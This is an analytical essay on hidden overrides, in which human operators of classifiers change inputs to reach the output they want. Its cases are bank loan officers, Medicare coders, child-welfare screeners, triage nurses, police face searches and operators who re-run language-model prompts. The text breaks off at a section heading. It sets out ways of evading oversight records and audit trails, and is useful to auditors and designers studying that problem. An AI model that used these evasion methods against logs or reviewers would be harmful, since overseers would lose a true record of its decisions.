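# When human operators change an AI classifier's inputs to get the output they want

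## What a hidden override is, and why hospital billing is the main evidence

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and child-protection agencies use software to sort cases, and many have staff whose job includes catching the software's mistakes. Lawmakers also rely on these reviewers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. This safeguard depends on reviewers overriding the software openly when they disagree with it. But reviewers often also enter the facts the software uses, and changing a fact can be quicker than contesting the output.

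Suppose a bank scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and approves those that score at least 60. A loan officer enters an applicant's income, debts and monthly living costs, and the score is 58. The officer has known the applicant for years and thinks the refusal is a mistake. The officer can fill out a form explaining why, which a credit manager reads, and is then responsible for the decision if the loan isn't repaid. The officer can also change the living costs from 1,400 euros to 1,150 and resubmit the application, which raises the score to 61. The bank's log then records that the model approved the loan and the officer agreed.

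The scoring model is a *classifier*, meaning any system, learned from data or written as rules, that turns recorded facts about a case into a category, score or recommendation. The loan officer is its *operator*, the person who enters or selects the inputs and whom the organisation expects to check the output. Sixty is the *cut-off*, the score at which the output changes from one category to another. Each submission of the applicant's figures is a *scoring trial*, and this applicant had two. If the officer had sent in the form, that would have been an *open override*, a recorded decision to depart from the classifier's output. Retyping the living costs was a *hidden override*, in which the operator changes, selects or re-enters inputs until the classifier returns the answer the operator prefers, and no override is recorded. This damages the *oversight record*, the logs, override rates and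 agreement statistics that the bank or its regulator uses to judge whether human supervision of the model works.

Whether the second entry was a hidden override depends on the *honest input*, meaning what the officer would have entered with no stake in the output. If 1,400 was a typing error and the applicant's statements show 1,150, the officer has made a correction, but if the statements show 1,400, the officer has made a false entry. Living costs, however, are an estimate, and a reasonable officer might enter anything from 1,100 to 1,450. An officer who chooses 1,150 because it clears the cut-off has entered a defensible number and has still overridden the model. An entry can be a hidden override even if the officer is right about the applicant. The officer may know something relevant that the model has no field for, and the bank will still learn the wrong thing from its log.

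Nobody observes the honest input, because it is what someone would have typed under other circumstances. Anyone counting hidden overrides therefore has to estimate it indirectly.

### Operators, applicants and intruders

Computer scientists who study manipulated inputs have mostly considered manipulation by the people being classified, rather than by the classifier's operators. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models a game between the designer of a classifier and the people it classifies. The designer publishes a rule *f* that gives each person +1 or −1. A person with true features *x* can present features *y* instead, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a person who would be rejected will change their features if they can reach an accepted *y* at a cost below 2. The designer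 foresees this and picks the rule whose verdicts, after everybody has moved, match the correct verdicts as often as possible. In simple cases, the designer takes the cut-off that would be right if nobody moved and makes it stricter by about the furthest distance people would move to be accepted. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success, and parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

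An operator differs from those parents in ways that matter for fixing the problem. A loan officer can change a figure with a few keystrokes, whereas the parents have to buy the books. The officer also handles hundreds of applications, rather than just one, and learns where the cut-off lies. The applicant may never know that the figures changed. The designer's remedy works badly here because if the bank raises its cut-off from 60 to 63 to allow for officers who shade the figures, it also turns away other officers' customers who score between 60 and 63. The most serious difference is that the bank relies on the officer to catch false figures. The officer may notice when an applicant pads an income figure, but the bank loses that check when the officer does the padding.

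An outside attacker who breaks into a lending system has to get past passwords and access controls, and a security team can look for the traces. The officer is authorised to make every entry, so the access log contains nothing unusual.

### Three choices and what they pay

An operator who dislikes an output can accept it, override it openly or override it covertly. The numbers in this table are invented to make the choice easier to reason about. The preferred outcome is worth 10 to the operator. An open override carries a burden of 4 in time, explanation and exposure, and the manager agrees in 80% of cases. A covert override carries a burden of 0.5 and works 90% of the time, with a 2% chance of discovery and a penalty of 50 if discovered.

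| Choice | Chance of preferred outcome | Cost | Expected penalty | Expected payoff | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the output | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Agreement |
| Override openly | 80% | 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 | Override |
| Override covertly | 90% | 0.5 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 − 1 = 7.5 | Agreement |

With these numbers, the covert route comes out ahead by 3.5. Its better odds of success add 1 and its expected penalty subtracts 1, so the entire 3.5 comes from retyping a field taking less effort than filling in a form.

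The covert route is better whenever its extra chance of success times the value of the outcome, plus the cost it saves, exceeds the chance of discovery times the penalty. Here the gain is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 and the expected penalty is 1. The bank can reverse the choice by bringing the cost of an open override below 0.5, so that the open route yields more than 7.5, or by raising the chance of discovery above 9%, since 9% of 50 is 4.5. If it does both, each change can be smaller. For example, if an open override has a cost of 2, the chance of discovery has to exceed only 5%.

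Other plausible remedies do much less. A bank that granted every open override would lift the open payoff to 6, still short of 7.5. A bank that left detection at 2% and relied on severity alone would need a penalty above 225, more than four times the present one. (Conscience counts too. An officer who feels a false entry as a cost of more than 3.5, on top of the 0.5 for the effort, will fill in the form, which is one reason why two officers at neighbouring desks can behave quite differently under the same rules.)

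Operators also interfere more often when they can do it covertly. Suppose the value of the preferred outcome varies from case to case. An open override is worth the trouble only when the outcome is worth more than 5 to the operator, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. A hidden override is worthwhile above about 1.7. When the outcome is worth between 1.7 and 5, an operator who has only the form lets the classifier's output stand, while an operator who can edit the inputs changes it. Many hidden overrides are therefore additional interventions that operators would not have made if they had to sign for them.

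This simple model assumes that the operator is indifferent to risk and well informed about the chance of discovery, but people act on what they believe that chance to be. The model is useful because it shows which quantities an investigator should try to measure: the value of the outcome, the effort each route takes, the odds of success and the risk of discovery. In most workplaces nobody knows any of them. Hospital billing is the main exception, because published prices show how much a changed input is worth.

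### How recorded diagnoses become a payment

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It pays hospitals a single amount for each inpatient stay, rather than paying item by item, and the stay's classification at discharge sets that amount, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. The classification is called a *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), and software assigns it based on the diagnoses and procedures recorded for the stay.

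After a patient leaves the hospital, a medical coder, who is a hospital employee or contractor, reads the chart and translates it into standard codes for one principal diagnosis (the reason for the admission) and any secondary diagnoses and procedures. Software called a grouper then uses the principal diagnosis to place the stay in a broad body-system category, such as respiratory disease. Next, it checks whether the patient had an operation that puts the stay in a surgical group. If not, it finds the family of medical groups that includes the principal diagnosis. Finally, it compares the secondary diagnoses with two official lists, one of "complications or comorbidities" and a shorter one of "major" ones.

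Pneumonia shows how much that last step can matter. Under the rules for fiscal year 2027, in force since October 1, 2026, CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) assigns a simple pneumonia to DRG 193 if the record lists a major complication, to DRG 194 if it lists only a lesser one, and to DRG 195 if it lists neither. A single code can therefore change the group. For example, patients with pneumonia often arrive short of oxygen. If the physician writes "hypoxia", the group stays the same, but if the physician writes "acute respiratory failure", the coder can enter a major complication, which moves the stay to DRG 193. Both phrases may be fair descriptions of the same patient. A DRG has no score and so no numerical cut-off, but adding one listed diagnosis can change the group just as crossing a cut-off would.

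Adding a secondary diagnosis changes the classification of some conditions but not others. The CMS manual divides pulmonary embolism into two groups, with and without a major complication, but puts pulmonary edema and respiratory failure in a single group regardless of secondary diagnoses. The present scheme dates from 2007. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?*, a 2018 conference abstract, describes how Medicare then split conditions into as many as three levels of severity and gave each level its own weight, so that a hospital earns more for a patient whose record shows a more severe condition.

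Medicare calculates a hospital's payment by multiplying a base rate by the weight of the assigned DRG, as CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS* explains. For fiscal year 2027, the national base rates are $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary from August 2026. Together they come to $7,389.01 before adjustments for local wages and other factors, so each 0.1 of weight is worth about $739 to the hospital.

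The pair of groups at the top of the list is an extreme example. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price list reproduces the federal weights for fiscal year 2026, which expired at the end of September 2026. It gives a heart transplant or an implanted heart-assist system a weight of 28.0239 with a major complication and 11.3318 without one. At that year's combined base rate of $7,276.76 (the IHA summary lists its two components), the hospital receives about $203,900 for the stay with the complication and about $82,500 without it, a difference of about $121,500. An auditor checking a current bill needs the corrected 2027 weights, because CMS issued a correction notice on September 29. The revised files are on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026).

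Few hospitals do many heart transplants, and most of the money comes from smaller differences in payment. To measure these more ordinary gains, Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen (2016), in *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system*, calculated what a Norwegian hospital stood to gain between 1999 and 2008 when a patient was coded into the complicated group of a pair instead of the uncomplicated one. They multiplied the difference in weight between the two groups by the share of hospital funding that depended on activity, which ranged from 40 to 60%. For adult pneumonia, the gain averaged 0.31 of a DRG point, or roughly 1,125 euros for one additional diagnosis at the 2008 value of about 3,629 euros a point. The condition accounted for some 186,500 discharges over the decade.

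### Upcoding, or just better coding

*Upcoding* means recording diagnoses or severity so that a case falls into a better-paid category than honest coding would put it in. It is the billing form of the hidden override, because the grouper runs as its makers intended but produces the output the hospital wanted. *Coding intensity* is a broader, more neutral term for how many diagnoses, and how severe, a hospital or insurer records for a patient of given health. It can rise without any dishonesty.

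In the Norwegian data, 71% of adult pneumonia discharges fell in the complicated group. This seemingly high share is not evidence of anything by itself, since pneumonia patients in hospital are often old and have other illnesses. People in the field have long disagreed about how to interpret such figures. Anthun and colleagues trace the term "DRG creep" to Simborg, who called it "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" to increase revenue. The Norwegian government body responsible for the DRG system uses the same term for patients whose coding has become more complete. On that view, a hospital that starts listing every secondary diagnosis once money depends on it is correcting incomplete records.

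The completeness view has merit, and it complicates the idea of honest input. A coder with no stake in the output may skip a true secondary diagnosis because finding it takes ten minutes. If recording the diagnosis brings a payment, the coder looks for it. The resulting entry differs from the one a disinterested coder would have made, but it is more accurate. A gap between actual and honest inputs is therefore evidence that the stake changed the record, but further evidence is needed to tell whether the change made the record more or less accurate. Anthun and colleagues faced this problem with the general time trend in their model, which they conceded could reflect both better coding and any fraud that their price measures missed.

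### Why researchers can measure it here

Hospital billing is close to an ideal setting for studying how people treat a classifier's inputs when the output matters to them. The rule is public, so anyone can compute which group a given set of codes produces and how much each further code would add to the payment. That amount varies sharply between conditions and changes on known dates, which gives researchers comparisons that a bank's private scoring model seldom offers. Researchers also have many records to work with. Anthun and colleagues used 3.18 million discharges, and *From downcoding to upcoding* (Milcent, 2019) used 145 million French hospital stays. Auditors can also recode a stay from the patient's chart, which is about as close as anyone gets to observing the honest input.

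Milcent also describes the underlying weakness in terms that apply well beyond hospitals. Under payment by disease group, an algorithm assigns the group using recorded information, and the hospital writes the record. Hospitals can therefore influence the fee, although many economists regard the system as hard to manipulate because the fee attaches to the group and not to what the hospital chooses to do. In 2009 France added severity levels to its scheme, which raised the number of groups from about 800 to 2,200 and gave hospitals more inputs worth changing. Milcent found that hospitals responded by recording more severity without changing the care they gave.

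Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the connection from billing to machine learning in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*. They use "adversarial attack" to mean a change someone makes to an input to push a model into a particular output. The standard example adds faint noise to a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. They argued that people in medicine already had the motive and the means for such attacks, which many had treated as a laboratory curiosity. Their evidence was billing, where providers adjust codes to get claims past insurers' software. In one of their illustrations, an insurer refuses a claim under one set of codes and pays it under another, for the same patient. They argued that people would do the same to learned models as soon as money or treatment depended on them.

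They were worried about the reliability of medical models. Extending that worry to human oversight requires more care, because a hospital coder is only partly like the operator of an AI classifier.

### Where the analogy is weak

Coders rarely think that the grouper has misclassified a patient. They change the record to raise revenue, usually their employer's. In terms of the payoff table, the value of the preferred outcome is a difference in weights multiplied by a base rate, and in a given hospital and year it is the same for every pneumonia patient. For the loan officer, it varies with what the officer knows about the applicant. Billing data can therefore show how far inputs move as the stake grows, but they are little help in judging whether operators who disagree with a classifier pick out the cases it got wrong, which determines whether hidden overrides make decisions better or worse.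 The stake is also less personal than it sounds, because, as Anthun and colleagues note, the extra income in a public system stays in the hospital. A caseworker who believes that a family will lose its home may well feel more pressure than a coder does, or at least a different kind.

The grouper is also a fixed rule, though CMS revises it every year. A hospital can run the published logic on its own computers and see the result before it sends the bill, so it can always find out which inputs would lead to a better group. The boundary of a learned model is seldom public, and its operators have to find it through repeated scoring trials or office folklore, so covert manipulation takes more effort and is less certain to work, at least at first. In the 2027 revision, CMS added 14 groups and deleted 18, by the count in HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*. CMS also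 recalculates the weights from past claims, using discharges from October 2024 to September 2025 for the 2027 figures, as the IHA summary reports. If hospitals move mild cases into a complicated group, the average cost of that group falls and its weight should eventually fall too. The manipulated inputs therefore affect mostly prices, whereas in a classifier that retrains on its own past inputs they can change which cases go where.

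Hospital coders supply the grouper's inputs but are not appointed to oversee it. Regulators don't treat a coder's acceptance of DRG 193 as evidence that the software works, so upcoding distorts payments and health statistics without distorting any measure of human supervision. Evidence of damage to the oversight record itself has to come from places where operators are responsible for checking the software's output, such as banks and welfare offices, and there is less of it.

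For the payoff comparison, the main weakness of the billing evidence is that hospitals have no open override. A hospital that thinks DRG 195 underpays for a particular patient cannot send Medicare a form asking for DRG 193. It has only two distant substitutes, both described in the IHA summary. If a stay costs far more than its payment, the hospital receives an additional "outlier" payment, with the threshold for 2027 at $49,346. Anyone may also ask CMS to redraw a group for all hospitals, and the deadline for fiscal year 2028 is October 20, 2026. Billing studies can therefore inform three of the quantities in the table (what a changed input is worth, what it costs and how much the risk of an audit deters it), but they can't be used to estimate how many of a bank's officers would file an override form if doing so were easier.

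## The ways operators change what a classifier sees

An operator can steer a classifier by retyping a number, leaving out a fact, picking the more useful of two reasonable codes, or phrasing a question so that the client gives a particular answer. The table shows how the loan officer from the earlier example might use each of seven methods. The last column is the most important for finding a system's weak points, because the evidence is often outside the classifier's own log.

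| Method | What the loan officer does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Enters living costs of 1,150 euros when the statements show 1,400 | The applicant's bank statements |
| Leaving facts out | Doesn't enter a second loan | A credit register |
| Choosing among defensible codes | Enters a yearly contract that always gets renewed as permanent work | A pattern across many of the officer's cases |
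| Steering the interview | Asks, "Your costs are about 1,100, aren't they?" | A recording of the conversation |
| Choosing or editing the sample | Uploads the applicant's three best months of statements | The other months' statements |
| Re-entering until the case passes | Lowers the costs a little at a time until the score reaches 60 | A log of every scoring trial |
| Rewording or re-running | Has a language model assess the same application under several differently worded instructions | Every prompt and output, including the discarded ones |

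### False entries and convenient codes

Many American doctors have admitted to giving insurers false entries or choosing diagnosis codes to get care covered. In 1998 Matthew Wynia and colleagues mailed a survey to a random sample of 1,124 practising physicians, according to Halyard's *Study finds that US doctors must deceive insurers* (2000). Of these, 720 (64%) replied, and *JAMA* published the results in April 2000. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that 39% of those who replied had recently used at least one of three tactics to get a patient's care covered. According to Relias Media's *Study*, 28% had exaggerated the severity of a patient's condition, 24% had changed a diagnosis code, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient didn't have. These shares add up to 62%, so many of the doctors must have used more than one tactic.

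The harder a tactic was to defend, the fewer doctors admitted to it. Severity is a matter of degree, whereas an invented symptom is simply a lie. These are self-reports, and some doctors may have kept quiet even in a mail survey, so the true figures could be higher. (Doctors who were angry with insurers may also have been more likely to reply, which would push the figures the other way.)

Unlike most hospital coders, these doctors disagreed with the decision they were trying to change. They expected an insurer to refuse care they thought a patient needed.

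A false entry is in principle easy to prove by comparing it with the facts, but this is harder when the operator also writes the records an auditor would check. A doctor who reports a nonexistent symptom to an insurer, for example, usually writes the patient's chart too and can add the symptom there. To catch it, an auditor needs a source that the doctor didn't write, such as a laboratory result.

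A convenient code is harder to catch because it may be true. One doctor told Medical Economics about spending 45 minutes trying to get a CT scan approved before a clerk said that "headache" would work, and they used that. If the patient did have a headache, an auditor comparing the claim with the chart would find nothing false, even though the doctor chose the diagnosis to get the scan approved. A single claim like this is weak evidence, but an auditor might notice if nearly all of one practice's scans were for headaches.

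Caseworkers at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin also adjust what they enter. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) is based on a two-year study of the agency, in which Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency assesses each foster child with CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a 104-item form designed to help a care team discuss a child's needs. Staff now also have to enter the answers into an algorithm, which recommends mental-health services and a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents. A caseworker completes the form with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and then every six months.

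The form covers behaviour over the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who has a severe depressive episode every holiday season, which forces one of the foster parents to quit work to provide care. Staff expect the episode and raise the scores beforehand. These entries are false under the form's rules, but they probably predict the child's needs better than honest ones would. Four-fifths of the interviewees said they had to use the placement CANS recommended, so they could not openly override it.

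Caseworkers generally score the child on paper while talking to the foster parents and type in the answers later. An auditor could compare the two versions but would miss any adjustments the caseworker had already made on paper. Saxena and Guha also found that experienced caseworkers teach new ones how to increase a payment without arousing suspicion. Their study shows that the practice was familiar at one agency. They don't estimate how many assessments staff edited, and the study can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

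### Leaving facts out

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have fewer inputs to change. They answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports the county should investigate. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. A screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation has to go through a formal override.

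Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The scoring tool takes most of its inputs from saved records, so the staff couldn't change much without making the report less thorough or accurate. But they could leave a relative out, compute the score, then add the relative and compute it again. The researchers describe this as a way of learning how the tool worked, and don't report anyone keeping the relative out to get a lower score.

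Screeners select the types of allegation that apply to a report, which is one of the few inputs they can interpret for themselves. One of the 13 participants mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if the extra ones would raise the score unfairly, which comes closer to a hidden override. This single comment shows that screeners could influence the score this way, but it is little evidence of how often they did.

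The county had deliberately told staff very little about the model, because its designers feared that people who understood it would manipulate the data. The staff responded by experimenting and by betting informally on what score a case would get. They correctly noticed that repeated reports about the same family tend to raise the score. But they also believed that listing more people always raises it, when the model gives the number of children a negative weight. A screener who left a child off a report to lower the score could have raised it instead, other things being equal. Secrecy made manipulation less reliable, but it didn't stop staff from learning some of what affects the score.

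Omissions are difficult to audit because there is no entry to check, so an auditor has to find the missing fact in another source, such as a recording of the call, or in an earlier scoring trial that included it. An omission may also be sensible. In one Allegheny case, staff thought a father's records had driven up the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They overrode the tool openly. If they had instead left him out and got a low score, the outcome for the family would have been the same, but the county would have lost a record of the model counting someone who posed no immediate risk.

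### Steering the interview

Some operators get most of their inputs by asking questions, and the order and wording of the questions affect the answers. This happened at NHS Direct, a telephone health line in England where nurses used software to advise callers. The recommendations ranged from self-care to an emergency ambulance. O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses at 12 sites in 2000 for *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004).

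A nurse typically listened to the caller, chose a guideline such as "fever", asked its set questions and entered the replies. With experience, nurses learned what each guideline tended to recommend. One knew that the chest pain guideline would quickly produce an urgent recommendation. Another explained that a caller who reports chest pain may, after more questions, mention having just eaten a banana and lain down. Careful questioning is part of good nursing, because a caller with indigestion doesn't need an ambulance, but it also lets the nurse control which guideline the software runs.

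O'Cathain and colleagues found that nurses chose guidelines and routes through them so that the software would recommend what they already thought best. One spoke of "somehow making the guideline work for you". Nurses could usually override a recommendation, but managers at some sites forbade them to replace it with a less urgent one. A nurse at those sites who thought the software was too cautious could not openly correct it, so the obvious alternative was to choose a different route through the guideline.

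The practice seems to have continued after NHS Direct replaced its three systems with a single national one, CAS, in 2001. For *New Knowledge and New Constraints*, Smith, Valsecchi and colleagues (2006) carried out 64 interviews with nurses, managers and other staff at two sites in 2003 and 2004. Some nurses said they could get the outcome they wanted from CAS too. In *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise*, Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues (2005) also found that nurses used CAS in various ways that put their own expertise first, although it was meant to standardise calls.

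This doesn't show that callers got worse advice. O'Cathain and colleagues thought that the search for agreement might improve decisions, though nobody had tested that. They also relied on nurses' own accounts, and managers had picked many of the nurses they approached. But agreement in the oversight record could mean either that the nurse's judgment and the software's output had matched independently or that the nurse had changed the inputs to make them match, and the record didn't show which.

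A recording of the call could help, since an auditor could hear what the caller said before the nurse chose a guideline. At the sites Smith and colleagues studied, the clinical director, a doctor, monitored calls. But each site had only one clinical director, and the monitoring served mainly as training.

### Choosing or editing the sample

When the input is a photograph, an operator can change it by submitting a different one. Face-recognition software compares a submitted picture with a database of known people and returns a list of possible matches. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology recounts a case in which a suspect's photo produced no possible matches. The New York detectives thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they submitted a picture of Harrelson instead. They picked someone from the resulting list, and officers later arrested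 that person for petty theft.

Operators also edit photographs, which is less extreme than swapping them. In an affidavit, Garvie lists edits such as mirroring half a face to make a whole one, using a blur tool to add pixels to a poor picture, and combining the suspect's photo with someone else's. Garvie objects that each edit adds information that wasn't in the original and so doesn't reflect the suspect's identity. The software compares the whole submitted image with the database, so a close match may be to the parts the detective made up.

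The detectives' motive differs a little from the loan officer's. They wanted the software to return a usable list, but not necessarily to name a particular person. In this case, the output "no match" was a warning that the photograph was too poor to search with, and the detectives got round it by replacing the photograph.

This kind of manipulation is easy to expose if the police keep the original photo, every edited version and the result of each search. If they keep only the last search, a reviewer sees just a clear face and a plausible list of candidates. A reviewer who compares a candidate with the edited photo is also partly relying on the same edits that helped produce the match. The Harrelson case doesn't show that the police arrested the wrong person, or how often edited photos lead to mistakes.

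### Trying again until the answer changes

An operator who doesn't know which input to change can keep trying different changes until the classifier gives the output they want. Loan officers at one bank did this often enough that researchers could measure it from the bank's log, which kept every scoring trial. If a system overwrites each trial with the next, the record contains only the final inputs and the approval, so the case looks the same as one that passed the first time.

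Sometimes the operator doesn't need to change any facts to get a different score. One supervisor in Allegheny County saw a family's score fall from 14 to 7 on a repeat run with no apparent change to the inputs. Kawakami and colleagues don't explain the drop, and a record may have changed in the background. But if an unchanged case can get two scores, an operator can run it twice and keep the score they prefer.

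Language models make this easier. An organisation can use one to sort complaints, grade the urgency of letters or judge whether an application meets a rule. The model receives a *prompt*, which contains written instructions and the text to classify. An operator with access to the prompt can replace "Does the applicant have a stable income?" with "Is the applicant's income reasonably stable?" and run the case again. The operator can also switch models, or repeat the same prompt if the model's settings allow some randomness. The facts about the applicant stay the same, so an auditor who checks them against the documents will find nothing wrong.

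An operator who keeps rewording an input can quite quickly flip the verdict of even a fairly steady classifier. Suppose each new wording has a 15% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others. The chance that the verdict stays the same through five attempts is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The operator needs only one flip, so five attempts give a 56% chance of success, and ten give about 80%.

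Real attempts are rarely independent. Two wordings of the same question go to the same model with the same facts, so if the first doesn't change a clear refusal, the second probably won't either. In a borderline case, almost any rewording may change the verdict. The next table keeps the average chance of a flip at 15% per attempt but varies how that chance is distributed across cases.

| How likely each attempt is to flip the verdict | After 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
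|---|---|---|---|
| 15% in every case | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% in half the cases, never in the other half | 15% | 42% | 49% |
| Always in 15% of cases, never in the rest | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the bottom row the attempts are perfectly correlated, so repeating them doesn't raise the chance of a flip. In general, the chance of no flip in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a flip on each attempt in a given case. Because this function is convex, cases with a low *p* raise the average chance of no flip more than cases with a high *p* reduce it. Variation between cases therefore lowers the overall chance of at least one flip, as long as the average *p* stays the same. This is somewhat reassuring for an organisation whose clear cases are stable, but operators are most likely to try changing the inputs in borderline cases.

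The largest test of how much such choices matter comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether sentences from British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels, then with labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an error if the two results disagreed about whether there was a statistically significant difference, or about its direction.

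A researcher who picked one combination at random would have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A researcher who tried every combination and kept a convenient one could reach a wrong conclusion much more often. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

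These figures concern the conclusions of whole studies, each based on many labels, so they don't measure how often a new wording would flip the verdict on one loan applicant. They do show how much an operator gains by choosing after seeing the results, and how strongly attempts are correlated. For the seven best models, the average rate of false positives was about 27%. Those models and their prompts made at least 35 combinations, and if the errors had been independent, a researcher could have found a false positive for practically every hypothesis. Baumann and colleagues found one for 69.7% of hypotheses. By a rough calculation, that is about what a researcher would get from only four independent attempts, which at 27% each would find a false positive for about 72%.

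Errors were most common near the threshold for statistical significance, where the rate of false positives approached 70%. Single verdicts close to a cut-off are probably also the most prone to error. Whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was mattered little on average, accounting for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain. Rewording can still get an operator the output they want, because they need to flip only one result, and flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

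The models in the study, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Larger models made fewer errors, although the improvement slowed as they grew, so current error rates may well be lower. Whatever the rate, a final prompt and its output look the same whether the operator wrote one version or 20, and Baumann and colleagues consider honest and manipulated analyses almost impossible to tell apart afterwards. They recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they test. An organisation that classifies real cases can keep an equivalent record by logging every call to the model, including calls that staff make from a separate chat window, which the case system may never record.

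### Why operators do it

The same altered entry can come from quite different motives, and an organisation that treats them all as fraud will misread many of them.

Most of the doctors who misled insurers seem to have wanted to help a patient. In Wynia's survey, 37% said patients at least sometimes asked them to deceive an insurer, and 29% thought gaming the system was necessary for high-quality care, as California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS* reported. Doctors who held that belief or received such requests were more likely to use the tactics. The researchers, quoted by AAFP, suggested that these doctors may see manipulation as a "covert" form of patient advocacy, or even as a professional duty. A doctor with this motive may accept that the insurer applied its rules correctly but think the rules are bad.

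Professional disagreement is different because the operator thinks the classifier has got the case wrong. The nurse who steers away from the chest pain guideline believes the caller has indigestion. The consultant who raises a child's scores before the holidays believes a 30-day window misses something important. An organisation can learn the most from these overrides, since each one points to a possible fault in the model or the form.

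Money can influence operators even when it goes to someone else. A supervisor at the Wisconsin agency told Saxena and Guha that some foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next, and that caseworkers were pressured to score children higher. Caseworkers gave in partly because good foster homes are scarce and a child who has to move again is likely to do worse. They also thought the basic rate was too low. The payment formula adds to the pressure, because a child who improves in a good home gets a lower score at the next assessment, which reduces the foster parents' pay.

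Wanting to save time has less predictable effects. Doctors who felt rushed during appointments were more likely to manipulate insurers' rules, according to Relias Media's *Reports From The Field*, but in Allegheny County, time pressure encouraged people to accept the score. Supervisors had to write out their reasons for overriding a score of 18 or more, which they found tedious, and they rarely got a useful reply. They also knew an analytics team discussed override rates every month. Some staff said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement. This fits the loan officer's payoff comparison, in which accepting the output is the easiest choice when an open override is burdensome and the inputs are hard to change.

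Operators can also raise a score for one reason and lower it for another. The Wisconsin caseworkers raised CANS scores to increase foster parents' pay. But when the algorithm recommended a residential centre and few places were open, staff lowered the scores so that the child could go to a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs. An auditor who checked only the agency's average score could miss both kinds of edit, because they would partly cancel out.

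## Detecting hidden overrides in entry logs and score distributions

Operators gain most from edits that move a case across the cut-off. So even if edits cancel out in an agency's average score, they can still show up near the cut-off, either in a log of scoring trials or, if there is no log, in the distribution of final scores.

An entry log is better evidence than a score distribution because it contains the entries that the operator replaced. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses a log from a major European bank. The log covers 242,011 consumer loan applications between May 2008 and June 2010, on which 5,634 loan officers ran 442,255 scoring trials.

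### One loan, five trials

The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone with a rating worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's details and request a new rating. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for making a loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better, so an officer had much more to gain from reaching the cut-off than from improving the rating further.

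On May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11, an officer entered an application for a 4,000-euro loan. The log shows five trials.

| Time | Debts entered (euros) | Monthly income entered (euros) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | 23,000 | 1,900 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 pm | 23,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | 19,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Software rejects |
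| 4:16:23 pm | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The officer changed the applicant's debts from 10,000 to 19,000 and back to 10,000 in under 90 seconds, and kept the figure that passed. The log doesn't show what the applicant really owed, but the sequence is hard to read as a correction, because an officer who had found a mistake would have entered the right figure and stopped.

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. A reviewer using them would have seen debts of 10,000 euros, a rating of 11 and an accepted loan. The other four trials survived because one risk-management system happened to archive every trial. Officers were generally unaware of the archive, and risk managers had rarely looked at it. Before running any test, an auditor should find out whether the system stores every trial or overwrites the old ones. The auditor should also check whether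 an operator can abandon a case and open a new one for the same person, since that would split the trials between two records.

### Counting trials on each side of the cut-off

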